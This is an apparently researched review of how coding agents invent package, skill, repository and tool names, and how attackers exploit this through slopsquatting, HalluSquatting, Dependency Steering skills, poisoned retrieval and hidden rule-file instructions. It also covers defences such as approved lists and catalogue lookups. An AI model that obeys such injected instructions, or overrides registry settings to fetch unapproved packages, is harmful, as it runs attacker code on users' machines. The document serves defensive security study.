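Jiang and colleagues report that ConfuGuard reduced false positives from 77% to 13%, but the two percentages have different denominators. In their detailed results, ConfuGuard wrongly flagged 72 of 463 harmless packages, about 16%. Those 463 were in the sample because Typomind had flagged them. ConfuGuard also missed about one in eight of 443 known attacks.

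It performed less well when a security company used it. In three months, the company's analysts confirmed 301 threats, including 63 cases of malware and 230 suspected attacks that had not yet turned harmful. They labelled another 1,260 flagged packages as false positives, partly because they could not confirm suspicions about packages that did not yet contain malware. One customer complained that a warning about its package, which lacked a README, had damaged its reputation.

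ConfuGuard takes 6.8 seconds per package, compared with 0.12 seconds for Typomind, but it is still fast enough to check an agent's occasional new dependency. However, Jiang and colleagues exclude attacks whose package names do not resemble a trusted package's name, so ConfuGuard offers little protection against invented names of that kind.

Simpler rules check a package's metadata instead of comparing its name with similar ones. Hillah and colleagues assign a probability of 0.40 to a package that appeared within the past 180 days and has only one release, and 0.30 to a recent package with an empty author field. They estimated these probabilities rather than measuring them. Across 1,734 code samples from six models, the rules flagged ten samples that had passed an existence check. All ten flags came from two packages, and Hillah and colleagues do not claim that either is malicious. An empty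 author field is especially weak evidence, because under Python's packaging standard the field is blank when a project lists its author's name and email address together.

Raj and Sahu trained a classifier on ten features. Two of them, the number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link, provided 82% of its signal. A handwritten rule using two features did just as well. An attacker can satisfy such a rule by adding a second account and a link to any repository.

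Download counts are also unreliable. `openapi-generator-cli` had 3,994 downloads in one week while it was an empty placeholder, close to the 5,000 at which ConfuGuard treats a package as popular. Age is harder to fake, and a minimum age would have blocked installs of `react-codeshift` in its first days. But an attacker can wait until a package is old enough before adding malware. In 32 of the 240 npm attacks that Jiang and colleagues examined, the malware was added five or more days after the first release.

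Metadata is therefore better for deciding which packages a person should review than for approving packages automatically. A reasonable policy might require human review for any package that is less than 90 days old, has few users or comes from an unfamiliar publisher. The reviewer would compare the package with the one linked from the project's official website. That comparison would have exposed `react-codeshift`, because neither of the real projects mentions it.

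### Allowing only approved packages

With an approved list, the organisation installs only packages that somebody has already accepted, rather than looking for signs that a package is bad. An invented name is not on the list, so the install fails whether or not an attacker has registered it.

Organisations usually enforce the list with an internal registry, run on software such as Artifactory or Nexus, that holds the approved packages and all their transitive dependencies. The agent's pip and npm settings point to this server, which needs to refuse requests for any other package. Many companies run a cache that fetches any public package the first time somebody requests it, and such a cache will deliver an attacker's package just as PyPI would.

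An agent can override the settings by adding an option to the install command, or by working in a project whose own `.npmrc` file names a different registry. The network should therefore block direct connections from the agent's environment to public registries. It should also block installs from arbitrary Git repositories and web addresses, because an agent that cannot get a package from the internal server may try those instead.

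Most of the work in keeping a list of approved packages is reviewing new ones. Agents' pull requests rarely add a dependency, so a team that starts its list with the packages it already uses may have few requests to review, unless its agents also install many packages for quick jobs. If reviews take days, people will look for ways around the list. It helps if the agent can file a request with the package's age, publisher and source repository, then continue with approved packages.

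Packages on an approved list can still be unsafe. An attacker can take over an approved project and publish a malicious update, so the list should name exact versions. Reviewers can also approve a bad package, particularly if they only check that it exists.

### Keeping private names off public registries

An organisation's own packages need an extra rule. Suppose a company called Acme starts all its internal Python package names with `acme-`. An agent that has read Acme's code may invent another name in the same style. If the installer can reach PyPI, it will accept a package that an outsider has registered under that name.

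If a model invents a name for a private company package and an attacker registers that name on PyPI, the attack combines slopsquatting with dependency confusion. The usual protections against dependency confusion may not stop it. Some companies register their private package names on PyPI as empty placeholders, but they cannot do this for names a model has yet to invent. The Python package manager uv searches registries in order and by default stops at the first one that has the package, which protects a real private package if the private registry comes first. An invented name is not in the private registry, so uv continues to PyPI.

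The rule therefore has to cover every name that begins with the company's prefix, including names that do not exist:

1. For Python, set pip's `index-url` to the internal server and remove every `extra-index-url`, so that pip has only one place to look.
2. Configure the server never to forward requests for names that begin with `acme-`, and never to add public versions to a private package. The rule should also cover `acme_`, `acme.` and capital letters, because PyPI treats these spellings as the same name.
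3. For JavaScript, give private packages a scope, a prefix such as `@acme/`, and add a line to `.npmrc` that sends all requests for that scope to the internal registry. Register the scope on the public npm registry too. A computer without the `.npmrc` line will then get an error instead of a stranger's package.
4. Make the installer fail if the internal server is unavailable, with no public registry as a backup.

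A team can test the configuration by having the agent's environment try to install a random name that begins with the company's prefix. The install should fail, and the logs should contain no request to a public registry. The test is worth repeating with an option that points pip directly at PyPI, since this also checks the network block.

### Reducing invented names while the model writes

Another approach is to make the model invent fewer package names. In August 2026, Djire and colleagues compared seven ways of doing this without retraining the model. They tested the same eight small models and four programming languages as in their baseline measurements, for 32 combinations. They also wrote 4,000 hostile prompts, each telling the model to install a specific package that did not exist.

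The table shows their published rates, averaged over the 32 combinations. A token is the short piece of text, often part of a word, that a model produces at each step.

| Method | How it works | Invented names, ordinary prompts | Invented names, hostile prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Samples tokens at random according to their probability | 29.7% | 73.2% |
| Retrieval | Adds information about real packages to the prompt | 18.1% | 59.3% |
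| Self-refinement | Has the model revise its answer up to five times | 25.6% | 59.9% |
| Greedy decoding | Always takes the most likely token | 25.6% | 74.7% |
| Nudging | Takes tokens from a second model when the first is unsure | 26.5% | 73.8% |
| Contrastive decoding | Favours tokens that a stronger model prefers more than a weaker one | 29.8% | 74.8% |
| Active layer contrast | Compares the model's early and late layers at uncertain tokens | 33.8% | 81.1% |
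| DoLa | Compares early and late layers at every token | 38.0% | 84.9% |

Retrieval did best on average and had the lowest rate in 19 of the 32 combinations with ordinary prompts. For JavaScript, however, it raised the average rate from 23.4% to 36.1%, and seven of the eight models did worse with it. Djire and colleagues suggest that the npm retrieval index or its settings may be the cause. Anyone who uses retrieval should therefore measure its effect separately for each language.

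No method worked well against the hostile prompts. Methods that only adjust token probabilities don't use any information about which packages exist, and a name that appears in the prompt is more likely to appear in the answer. Retrieval produced the best single result, 11.4% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on Python, but its average was still 59.3%.

The methods that steer token choice also introduced syntax errors, mostly in Rust and JavaScript. With no defence or with greedy decoding, six of the eight models wrote programs with almost no syntax errors. In the worst case, 29% of the Rust programs that DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B wrote with nudging had one. Contrastive decoding, DoLa and nudging did reduce the number of bad coding patterns that an automated scanner found. Djire and colleagues did not test retrieval on full programs, so its effect on code quality is unknown.

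Greedy decoding gave the most relevant package recommendations on average and requires only a change of setting, so it is a sensible default for a small local model. But its benefit is modest, and these rates count only names missing from the registry, which a simple lookup would also catch.

### Restricting the names a model can write

PackMonitor prevents a model from finishing a package name that is not on a given list. Liu and colleagues used all 706,618 names on PyPI at the time. It works in four steps:

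1. Before the model runs, PackMonitor turns the list into a map of which characters can follow one another in a permitted name.
2. While the model writes, a parser watches for `pip install` inside a code block. Until that appears, the model writes normally.
3. After `pip install`, PackMonitor checks each possible next token. If the token would lead to a dead end on the map, PackMonitor changes the token's score to minus infinity, which gives it a probability of exactly zero.
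4. The model can end the name with a space or a new line only if what it has written so far is a complete name on the list.

Suppose the list contains only `flask`, `flask-login` and `fastapi`. After writing `flask`, the model can stop or add a hyphen. If it adds the hyphen, it can only complete the name as `flask-login`.

In tests of PackMonitor with five small models, the share of invented package names fell to zero, and answers took 7% to 28% longer. Scores on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, did not change. This is weak evidence that PackMonitor is harmless, because the problems involve writing functions rather than install commands, so it would seldom need to intervene.

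If the model starts to write an invented package name, PackMonitor diverts it to a real package whose name starts with the same letters. That package may be unrelated to the task or malicious. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. With an existence check instead, the install would fail, and somebody might notice the mistake.

The choice of list matters more than the method, because a full copy of PyPI includes every name that attackers have registered. An organisation could supply its approved list instead, and a list of 7,000 names loads in two milliseconds. The internal server would still need to enforce the same list, because Liu and colleagues tested only `pip install` commands in chat answers, not dependency files, Dockerfiles or complete agents. PackMonitor also needs access to the model's token scores, which an organisation has for models it runs itself but usually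 not for hosted ones.

### Training invented names away

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, change the model itself. Their method, adaptive unlearning, trains a model on its own mistakes:

1. The model answers programming requests that tend to produce invented names, then lists the packages its code needs.
2. A program looks up each package in a saved copy of PyPI's list. It marks every token as part of a real package name, part of an invented name, or other text.
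3. Training makes the real names more likely and the invented names less likely, while holding the other text close to what the model wrote before.
4. The model trains on the same answers several times before it writes new ones. When training made only one pass over each set of answers, the rate of invented names stayed at 13.8%, compared with 4.0% after 14 passes.
5. When a request no longer produces invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the process continues. This is meant to stop the model from merely memorising the right answer to one wording.

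Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses, one for each kind of token:

L = 1.00 × L(real) + 1.25 × L(invented) + 1.00 × L(other)

The losses for real names and other text are the usual ones in language-model training, and they fall as the model gives those tokens a higher probability. The loss for invented names falls as the model gives them a lower probability than the original model did. Separating the tokens this way means one answer can train the model both to favor real names and to avoid invented ones, for example when the answer lists one of each.

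The rate of invented package names fell from 21.23% to 2.56% for a DeepSeek-Coder model with 7 billion parameters, and from 27.75% to 6.13% for one with 16 billion. The smaller model's average score on coding tests rose slightly, from 66.98% to 68.57%, while the larger model's fell from 77.40% to 73.17%. An older method, fine-tuning on answers without invented names, lowered coding performance much more. According to Liu and colleagues, it reduced a DeepSeek-Coder model's HumanEval score from 72.6% to 45.7%.

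The improvement may be smaller on new tasks, because the 40 test requests were reworded versions of the only 20 requests used in training. Spracklen and colleagues also tested only Python and two models from one family.

Attackers could exploit the method by registering invented names before training begins. The program in step 2 would then mark those names as real, training would make the model more likely to recommend them, and nothing in the process would reveal the error. Spracklen and colleagues therefore advise auditing the saved copy of the registry for such packages before training. That audit needs the same evidence about publishers and package history as an approved list, because a name's presence in the registry does not show that the package is legitimate.

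## Resolving the names of skills, tools and repositories

A package name on PyPI or npm belongs to one project at a time, and popular names appear often in a model's training data. Skills, code repositories and MCP tools lack one or both of these advantages, so agents get their names wrong more often.

### Why these names are harder than package names

Skill catalogues are newer than most models' training data. Anthropic published the Agent Skills standard on 18 December 2025, so a model trained before then knows few published skills, if any. *Skills That Don't Exist* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that models make up a plausible name based on the task or borrow the name of a familiar product. When the researchers varied the randomness of the model GLM-4.5's output, it produced four different names for the skill `retellai-common-errors`, all wrong.

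A web search often fails to reveal that an agent has invented a skill name. If the name describes working with files, for example, the search will return many pages about working with files, whether or not anyone has published a skill under that name.

A GitHub repository is identified by its owner and its name. In `vinta/awesome-python`, for example, `vinta` is the owner. Users tend to remember only the name, and anyone can create another repository called `awesome-python` under their own account. When a user asks for a project by name alone, the agent has to supply the owner.

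The Model Context Protocol specification calls only for tool names to be unique within a server, so two servers can both offer a tool called `search`. An agent connected to both needs some other way to tell the tools apart.

### How often agents invent skill names

Yuan and colleagues sent 15,000 requests to 12 configurations (four standalone models and eight agents). They took 5,000 requests from developer forums and wrote the other 10,000 from the descriptions of popular published skills, so that each of these had a correct answer. They searched for every suggested name in the skill registries and on GitHub, and counted it as invented if they found it in neither.

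The share of invented names ranged from 6.5% to 62.0%. It averaged 43.1% for the forum questions and 29.4% for the requests with a known answer. Each distinct name counts once, however often a model suggests it, so these shares are not directly comparable with Churilov's shares of package mentions.

| Configuration | Distinct names suggested | Share invented | Requests with no suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
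| GPT-5.4-mini alone | 5,602 | 6.5% | 52.5% |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.4-mini | 1,231 | 23.3% | 92.2% |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4-mini | 4,677 | 25.5% | 56.1% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex | 3,770 | 29.2% | 76.2% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 234 | 34.6% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 2,051 | 36.7% | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 6,039 | 49.4% | 26.6% |
| OpenCode with Ministral-3 8B | 4,830 | 62.0% | 81.8% |

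All of these configurations except Opus 4.7 could search the web and had instructions to do so when unsure. Yuan and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4-mini's low rate of invented names to how often it gave no answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same model inside OpenClaw gave no answer about as often, yet its share of invented names was four times as high. The two configurations used different search tools, which may matter more.

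Opus 4.7 was the only model whose training data extended past the release of the standard, and only by about a month, to January 2026. Its result is therefore weak evidence of how a model trained on a year of published skills would behave.

The paper's totals are also inconsistent. Yuan and colleagues report 5,669 distinct invented names and 6,212 cases in which a configuration invented one of them, but the counts for the 12 configurations add up to 18,338. If the 6,212 cases include only names that failed every check, the overall share of invented names would be about 13% rather than 38%.

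### How few names an attacker needs

As with packages, an attacker benefits most from names that a model invents repeatedly. Yuan and colleagues ran 500 of the requests ten times each on seven configurations. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a name for a request, its most common invention appeared in an average of 7.8 of the ten runs. For the open models, the average was only 1.5 to 2 runs.

In this test, the 25 most common names account for 63% of Claude Sonnet's invented recommendations, and the top 50 account for 96%, so an attacker who registered all 50 would miss only 4%. Across all seven configurations, the top 500 names account for 57% of the invented recommendations.

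These figures apply only if the attacker knows which 500 requests users will make. On the full set of 15,000 requests, Claude Sonnet invented nearly 3,000 distinct names, and 50 of them would cover a much smaller share. The attack is still cheap, because publishing a skill costs almost nothing and an attacker can target requests that many people are likely to make.

Yuan and colleagues also showed that an invented name can lead to an installation. They published a harmless skill on GitHub under a name that Claude Code kept inventing, then repeated the original request and told Claude Code to install the skill it recommended. Claude Code found their repository and installed the skill. This was one demonstration in an isolated environment.

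Of the 5,669 invented names, 851 (15%) are also the names of existing packages on PyPI or npm. An agent that fails to find the skill might install the package instead, even if the package has nothing to do with the task.

### Filtering out invented skill names

Models are poor at telling whether a skill exists. Yuan and colleagues asked seven models whether skill names that those models had suggested were real. The models answered "no" for about 90% of the real names and about 90% of the invented ones. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on real and invented names, was 51%, compared with 50% for guessing.

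Typosquatting filters don't help much either, because only 9.3% of the invented names are close enough to a real skill's name for a filter to catch. The median invented name is six edits away from the nearest real one.

Retrieval from a catalogue worked much better. For each request, Yuan and colleagues searched an index of real skills for the ten closest matches and told the model to recommend only from that list. Across four open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, the average share of invented names fell from 40.8% to 3.2%. Asking the models to remove any name they could not verify reduced the share only to 33.2%, mainly because the models then suggested fewer skills.

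An agent that avoids invented names may still fail to find the right skill. All four models were bad at naming the correct skill, with or without retrieval. Retrieval raised the two weakest models' success rates from about 2% of requests to 13% and 15%, but lowered the two strongest models' rates from 16.5% to 10.0% and from 20.7% to 16.0%. The average rose from 10.3% to 13.6%. These results are more mixed than Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that retrieval "crippled" the agent's usefulness.

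The remaining 3.2% is avoidable, because the restriction was only an instruction in the prompt. A program could check the model's answer against the ten retrieved names and reject it if it doesn't match one.

Another defence accepts a name only if at least two models suggest it independently. Across the 12 configurations, this rule removed 92.8% of the invented names but kept only 44.8% of the real ones. Requiring three models removed over 98% of the invented names and kept 21.9% of the real ones. An organisation that runs only two models would probably keep fewer real names, because both would have to suggest each one. The two-model rule also accepts the 410 invented names that several configurations share, which are the most valuable names for an attacker to register.

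### Guessing who owns a repository

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, studied an attack they call HalluSquatting, in which an attacker registers the wrong identifiers that models produce for popular repositories and skills. They first asked six models for a command to clone (download a copy of) each of 15 repositories, giving only the repository's name and repeating each request 100 times.

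The models gave a wrong address 0.9% of the time for five well-known projects created between 2013 and 2018, but 92.4% of the time for ten popular projects from 2025. This is probably because the older projects were in the training data and most of the newer ones were not.

An attacker could not have immediately used most of the wrong addresses. In 27% of the answers about recent projects, the owner's account did not exist, so anyone could have registered it. The other wrong answers mostly named an existing account or contained a placeholder. A command that uses one of these addresses usually fails, but it can fetch an unrelated project.

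Models often repeated the project's name as the owner's name. Maintainers of a new project can protect their users by registering that account themselves.

Spira and colleagues tested the command-line version of Cursor with three models and nine phrasings of the request. The agent got the repository's address right 93.4% of the time when it searched the web before cloning, but wrong 99.1% of the time when it did not. Search probably works better here than for skills because the user supplies the project's real name, and its GitHub address includes the owner.

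However, how often the agent searched depended on the model and the wording of the request. When asked to "clone" a repository, Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 21%. When asked to print a command for cloning it, Gemini searched in 2% and Claude in 49%. It is therefore safer for the program around the model to require a lookup every time. Even then, a search can return the wrong project if two share a name. For one such repository, all three models gave a wrong address about half the time, even with a phrasing that worked well for most other repositories.

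### Requests for skills on ClawHub

Spira and colleagues found similar errors in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that installs skills from ClawHub. Every skill on ClawHub has a display name, which several skills may share, and a slug, the unique identifier used to install it. The two can be very different. For example, the skill displayed as "Baidu Wenku AIPPT" has the slug `ai-ppt-generator`. A user who copies the display name from the website gives the agent too little information to work out the slug.

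In ten runs for each of 14 skills, OpenClaw with Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose an unregistered slug 127 times out of 140. It sometimes turned the display name into a slug and sometimes left out a word that it seemed to treat as filler. The rate for ClawHub as a whole is probably much lower, because the researchers picked skills whose names were likely to cause these errors.

Searching ClawHub did not always make recovery possible. Three of the skills had Chinese documentation, and none of the three appeared in the first ten results for an English request.

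### From a wrong name to running code

Spira and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could use these errors to run code on the user's machine. They registered invented identifiers and published harmless copies of the real components under them. To test code execution, they added simulated malicious code to the copies on their own machines.

| Agent and model | Fetched the wrong component | Ran the test code, overall |
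|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 of 20 | 25% |
| Cursor CLI, Grok Code | 17 of 20 | 30% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 | 10 of 20 | 20% |
| Windsurf, SWE-1.5 | 20 of 20 | 65% |
| Copilot Chat, GPT-4.1 | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| Cline, KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 11 of 20 | 45% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 Codex | 10 of 10 | 40% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
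| ZeroClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| NanoClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 100% |

The first six rows list coding assistants that cloned a repository, and the other five list personal assistants that installed a skill. Some coding assistants read the downloaded files and ran the code without another message from the user. Others did so only after the user asked an ordinary follow-up question, such as how to run the project.

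The samples are too small to rank the products. With 20 runs, a result of 25% is compatible with a true rate from 11% to 47%, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%. All the coding assistants were tested on the same repository, which the researchers chose as a case study. The test code also did not go through GitHub's or ClawHub's malware checks, which might have caught a real attack.

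Most vendors that replied did not accept the finding as a vulnerability in their own product. GitHub said that creating a repository under an available name is expected behaviour. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor said their bug bounty programmes exclude such problems. NanoClaw's developers pointed out that the code had stayed inside the container that isolates the agent from the rest of the machine. OpenClaw replied that a user who installs a skill has chosen to trust it, but in these tests the user had asked for a different skill.

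Google passed the report to a product team, and Cline said it would consider warnings or other guardrails. ClawHub agreed that wrongly resolved names are a supply-chain risk and was considering reserving risky names and requiring a lookup before installation. Until such changes are made, the organisation running an agent has to add the lookup itself.

### Calls to tools that do not exist

Models also call tools that are not available. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) explains that an agent may invent a tool when none of the available ones suits the task. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) argues that improving a model's reasoning makes tool hallucination worse. Its measure of tool hallucination also includes cases in which the model answers without a tool, which pose no supply-chain risk.

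Unfamiliar names make these errors more likely. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models about 1,000 tasks with a list of tools, then replaced the correct tool with an equivalent under a different name. GPT-6.1 Sol's error rate rose from 3.9% to 19.6%, and Kimi K3's from 4.9% to 26.7%. Two other recent models showed similar increases. All four ran without extended reasoning, and the error rates count both invented tools and real but unsuitable ones.

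The danger of an invented tool depends on how the program handles the call. If the program has a fixed list of tools, it can check the list and return an error. The model then tries something else, and no outside code runs. If the program instead searches a public registry for the missing tool and installs whatever matches, the call works like a slopsquatted install command. An attacker who has registered the name can run code and receives any data the model included in the call.

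A fixed list protects the user only if the program checks it. Li and Gao (2025) found in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* that Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline ran the tool a model returned without independently verifying it. These programs could also invoke a tool that no longer existed if it still appeared in the conversation history.

### Two servers with the same tool name

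A tool that exists can also come from the wrong server. In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) connected five models to two MCP servers. One server offered a legitimate tool for fetching and storing a dataset, and the other belonged to a simulated attacker. They varied how closely the attacker's tool resembled the real one and ran each combination 50 times per model.

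The table shows how often each model chose the attacker's tool. The input format is the list of arguments that the tool accepts.

| What the attacker's tool copies | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Name and description | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Name and input format | 0% | 12% | 60% | 28% | 40% |
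| Name, description and input format | 6% | 100% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Input format, with a description that claims official approval | 0% | 4% | 42% | 50% | 20% |

A shared name alone rarely misled the models. When the attacker copied everything, three of the five models chose the attacker's tool every time, even though half of the prompts stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider. A model choosing between two tools that look identical should pick each about half the time, so something else, perhaps their order in the list, probably decided the outcome.

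Claude Sonnet 5 asked the user for clarification in the other 94% of these runs. Asking is safer than choosing silently, but the user needs to see which server each tool comes from. Banning duplicate names would not solve the problem, because the attacker's tool in the last row of the table has an unrelated name.

The program that connects the servers has to track which server each tool came from. The protocol's specification suggests adding a server identifier to the start of each tool name. The identifier should come from the organisation's own configuration, because a malicious server can give itself any name. Some software only makes the names unique. *Class DefaultMcpToolNamePrefixGenerator*, from the Java framework Spring, adds a counter to duplicates, so the second `search` becomes something like `alt_1_search`. Neither the model nor the user can tell from this name which server provides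 the tool.

Removing duplicates automatically is even riskier. *ETDI* (2025) warns that a program may keep the malicious copy because it found that one first. Built-in tools need protection too. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes how a server could register a tool under the same name as the agent's own file-reading tool and receive calls meant for the built-in one.

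### Using full identifiers from a catalogue

An agent should load a component by an identifier that can refer to only one thing.

| Component | Ambiguous request | Full identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Display name or description | Registry, publisher, slug and version |
| Repository | Project name | Host, owner, repository name and commit (an exact saved state of the code) |
| MCP tool | Tool name | Server's entry in the organisation's configuration, plus the tool name |

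The model should not write these identifiers from memory. The program around it can supply them in four steps:

1. The model describes what it needs, and the program searches a catalogue.
2. The program returns a short list of matches with their full identifiers.
3. The model picks one or answers that none fits. The program rejects any identifier that is not on the list.
4. The program fetches that exact component and records the identifier, so that later runs do not have to choose again.

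The `react-codeshift` example shows why the catalogue should contain only approved components rather than everything in a public registry. To add a repository to the catalogue, a person can follow the link from the project's official website and enter the full address.

The model needs to be able to answer that no skill fits. Even with retrieval, the models that Yuan and colleagues tested seldom found the right skill, and an agent can often do the task without a skill. A wrong but approved skill may waste time or spoil the result, so the user should be able to see which skill the agent chose.

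A team can test the whole arrangement in three ways. If the team asks for a skill that does not exist, the agent should install nothing. If it asks for a recent repository by its project name alone, the agent should use the catalogue's address. If it connects a harmless second server that copies one of the agent's tools, the agent should call the original server or stop and ask.

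## How agents choose among real packages and how attackers influence the choice

When several real packages can do the same job, an agent chooses among them partly from text that strangers wrote. An attacker can therefore influence the choice without relying on the agent getting a package name wrong.

### What an agent bases its choice on

Agents usually start with packages the model remembers. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that models rely heavily on widely adopted libraries, which may lead them to overlook newer ones that suit the task better. This mostly helps security, because an attacker cannot easily make a new package as well known as `requests` or `pandas`. It probably helps least in young fields, such as tools for launching cryptocurrency tokens, where no package is well known.

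An existing project narrows the choice further. Twist and Zhang found that the packages agents add are mostly for testing and development. Much of the variety in packages came from a few pull requests that set up new projects, so an attacker probably has the best chance of influencing an agent's choice when the agent is starting a new project.

If the model cannot produce a suitable package name from its training, the agent can search for one. *ImportSnare* (2025) describes an attack on this search, in which an attacker adds documents recommending a malicious package to a collection that the model searches for coding help. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or knowledge of the user's exact question.

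A search often leads to a package's README or registry page, which the package's publisher writes. According to *Compaction Laundering* (2026), security tools monitor the code of dependencies, but none of them checks the documentation.

The agent also follows instructions it loaded before the task began, from skills and from rule files such as AGENTS.md, which tell agents how to work on a project. In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that many users download rule files that others have shared, because writing a good one takes considerable effort.

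### PromptMink

Pezo (2026), in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, gives ReversingLabs' own account of the PromptMink campaign.

The attackers published two layers of npm packages. The packages in the first layer were bait. They offered cryptocurrency functions and contained no malicious code. Each listed many dependencies. Most of these were popular and genuine, but a few were malicious packages from the second layer, so anyone who installed the bait also installed the malicious code.

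This arrangement let the attackers replace the malicious part while the bait kept its reputation. ReversingLabs began detecting `@hash-validator/v2` as malicious on 25 September 2025, and npm removed it on 7 October. The same day, the attackers published its code as `@validate-sdk/v2`, then updated the bait package `@solana-launchpad/sdk` to use it. Pezo counted more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months. The early versions stole configuration files, which often hold passwords and keys. Later ones could also copy entire projects and give the attackers a way to log in to the victim's machine.

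On 28 February 2026, a commit that lists Claude Opus as a co-author added `@solana-launchpad/sdk` to openpaw-graveyard, an autonomous trading agent. The details in Pezo's account show that this bait package was itself clean but had a malicious dependency, so reading its own code would not have revealed the problem. Pezo's summary, however, describes the package the coding agent added as malicious.

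The co-author line is good evidence that Claude worked on the commit, but it does not show whether Claude or the developer chose the package, or what either had read about it.

There is less evidence that the attackers wrote their documentation to persuade agents. Pezo infers this from the number of packages, from READMEs that boast about how well the packages work, and from two cases in which agents used the packages. The other case is a January 2026 post on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, where a bot said that `@solana-launchpad/sdk` had a function it needed to create a cryptocurrency. But a boastful README could appeal to people too. Pezo also says that the packages were more successful at fooling agents than at fooling humans, but gives no figures for either.

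The evidence that the attackers themselves used a language model is stronger. They left model output in one README, including a question about whether to "also obfuscate the README a bit".

Pezo attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a North Korean group that The Hacker News (2026) also links to a scam involving fraudulent IT workers. The clues include the focus on cryptocurrency, the use of the hosting service Vercel, the addresses that received stolen data, and months of work on a single package. Many criminals target cryptocurrency and use ordinary hosting services, so those two clues are weak evidence. The packages also overlap with earlier campaigns that researchers had tied to the group, and the attackers repeated the group's mistake of publishing readable copies of their malicious code. These similarities make the attribution plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial.

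### Steering the choice through a skill

*Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a skill can change a model's choice of package. It describes an attack called Dependency Steering, in which someone modifies a skill so that the model is more likely to choose a particular package during ordinary programming tasks.

They tested five open models on programming prompts published by Spracklen and colleagues, using only those related to `requests`, a popular Python library for web requests. The attacker's package had an invented name that resembled `requests`. An attack succeeded if that name appeared in the answer's imports, install commands or dependency files.

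The table compares a skill that openly recommends the package with a skill whose wording an automated search improved over ten rounds. Both sets of tasks involve packages or questions that have long been popular.

| Model | Model-written tasks, open recommendation | Model-written tasks, optimised wording | Stack Overflow tasks, open recommendation | Stack Overflow tasks, optimised wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
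| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 79% | 2% | 39% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 35% | 13% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 67% | 90% | 27% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 61% | 94% | 22% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 88% | 100% | 28% | 62% |

With an unmodified skill, the models invented a package in 0% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the tasks. Larger Qwen models were no safer than smaller ones. The Qwen percentages for model-written tasks seem to rest on only about 30 tasks per model, so small differences mean little.

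Bayesian optimisation, an older search method, did better than Liu and colleagues' method in a few cases, including 32% against 22% for Phi-4-mini on recent Stack Overflow questions. Their claim that their method beat both baselines in every setting is therefore not quite right.

When the skill openly recommended a misspelling of `requests`, two of the five models never used it, probably because they corrected the spelling. Optimised wording overcame this, and the attack succeeded 61% to 100% of the time.

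The high rates in the table come from a search that did not account for stealth, so they do not measure how well a carefully hidden attack works. In a separate test, success fell to 0% when the skill omitted the package's name or heavily obscured it. Splitting the name into pieces made little difference to the success rate. A defender can therefore search skills for package names that are not on the approved list, although a simple text search will miss a split name.

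Most scanners did not flag the skills. Two tools that look for known patterns found nothing, and a third rated the skills low risk. That rating is hard to interpret, because Hsu and colleagues found that the same tool rated a harmless skill high risk. Of four tools that use language models or agents, only Snyk's flagged the skills. SandyClaw, which runs a skill in isolation and monitors its behavior, also flagged them.

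Liu and colleagues then used the warnings to revise the attack on Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. Snyk's tool no longer reported a problem, and SandyClaw's rating dropped from malicious to suspicious. The revised attack still worked 66% of the time, down from 90%.

### From a recommendation to running code

The Dependency Steering tests measured only what models wrote. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues let agents install and run the packages. They hid instructions in rule files and put harmless stand-ins for malicious packages on a private copy of PyPI. Each stand-in worked like the real package it replaced, so the finished program could run normally.

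Their main test ran the open-source agent OpenHands with five open models on tasks for five popular Python packages. On average, the agents imported the attacker's package in 79% of the tasks for which they would normally have imported the real one. In 68% of the tasks where the original code ran successfully, the new code also ran and triggered the stand-in.

Wang and colleagues highlight their method's advantage over a handwritten attack that succeeded in only 15% of tasks. Its advantage over the strongest older method they tested, an automated search called TAP, is smaller, because TAP averages about 45% across the same results.

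The agents ran without manual confirmation, so the experiment does not show how often a person would have stopped them. Prompt-injection detectors either missed most of the malicious rule files or flagged too many harmless ones.

### Instructions that name no package

A skill can also make a model invent more packages without naming any of them. Hsu and colleagues tuned skills to encourage imagination and completeness. On one set of prompts, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B invented at least one package in 3.5% of its responses with a normal skill and 57.8% with the modified skill.

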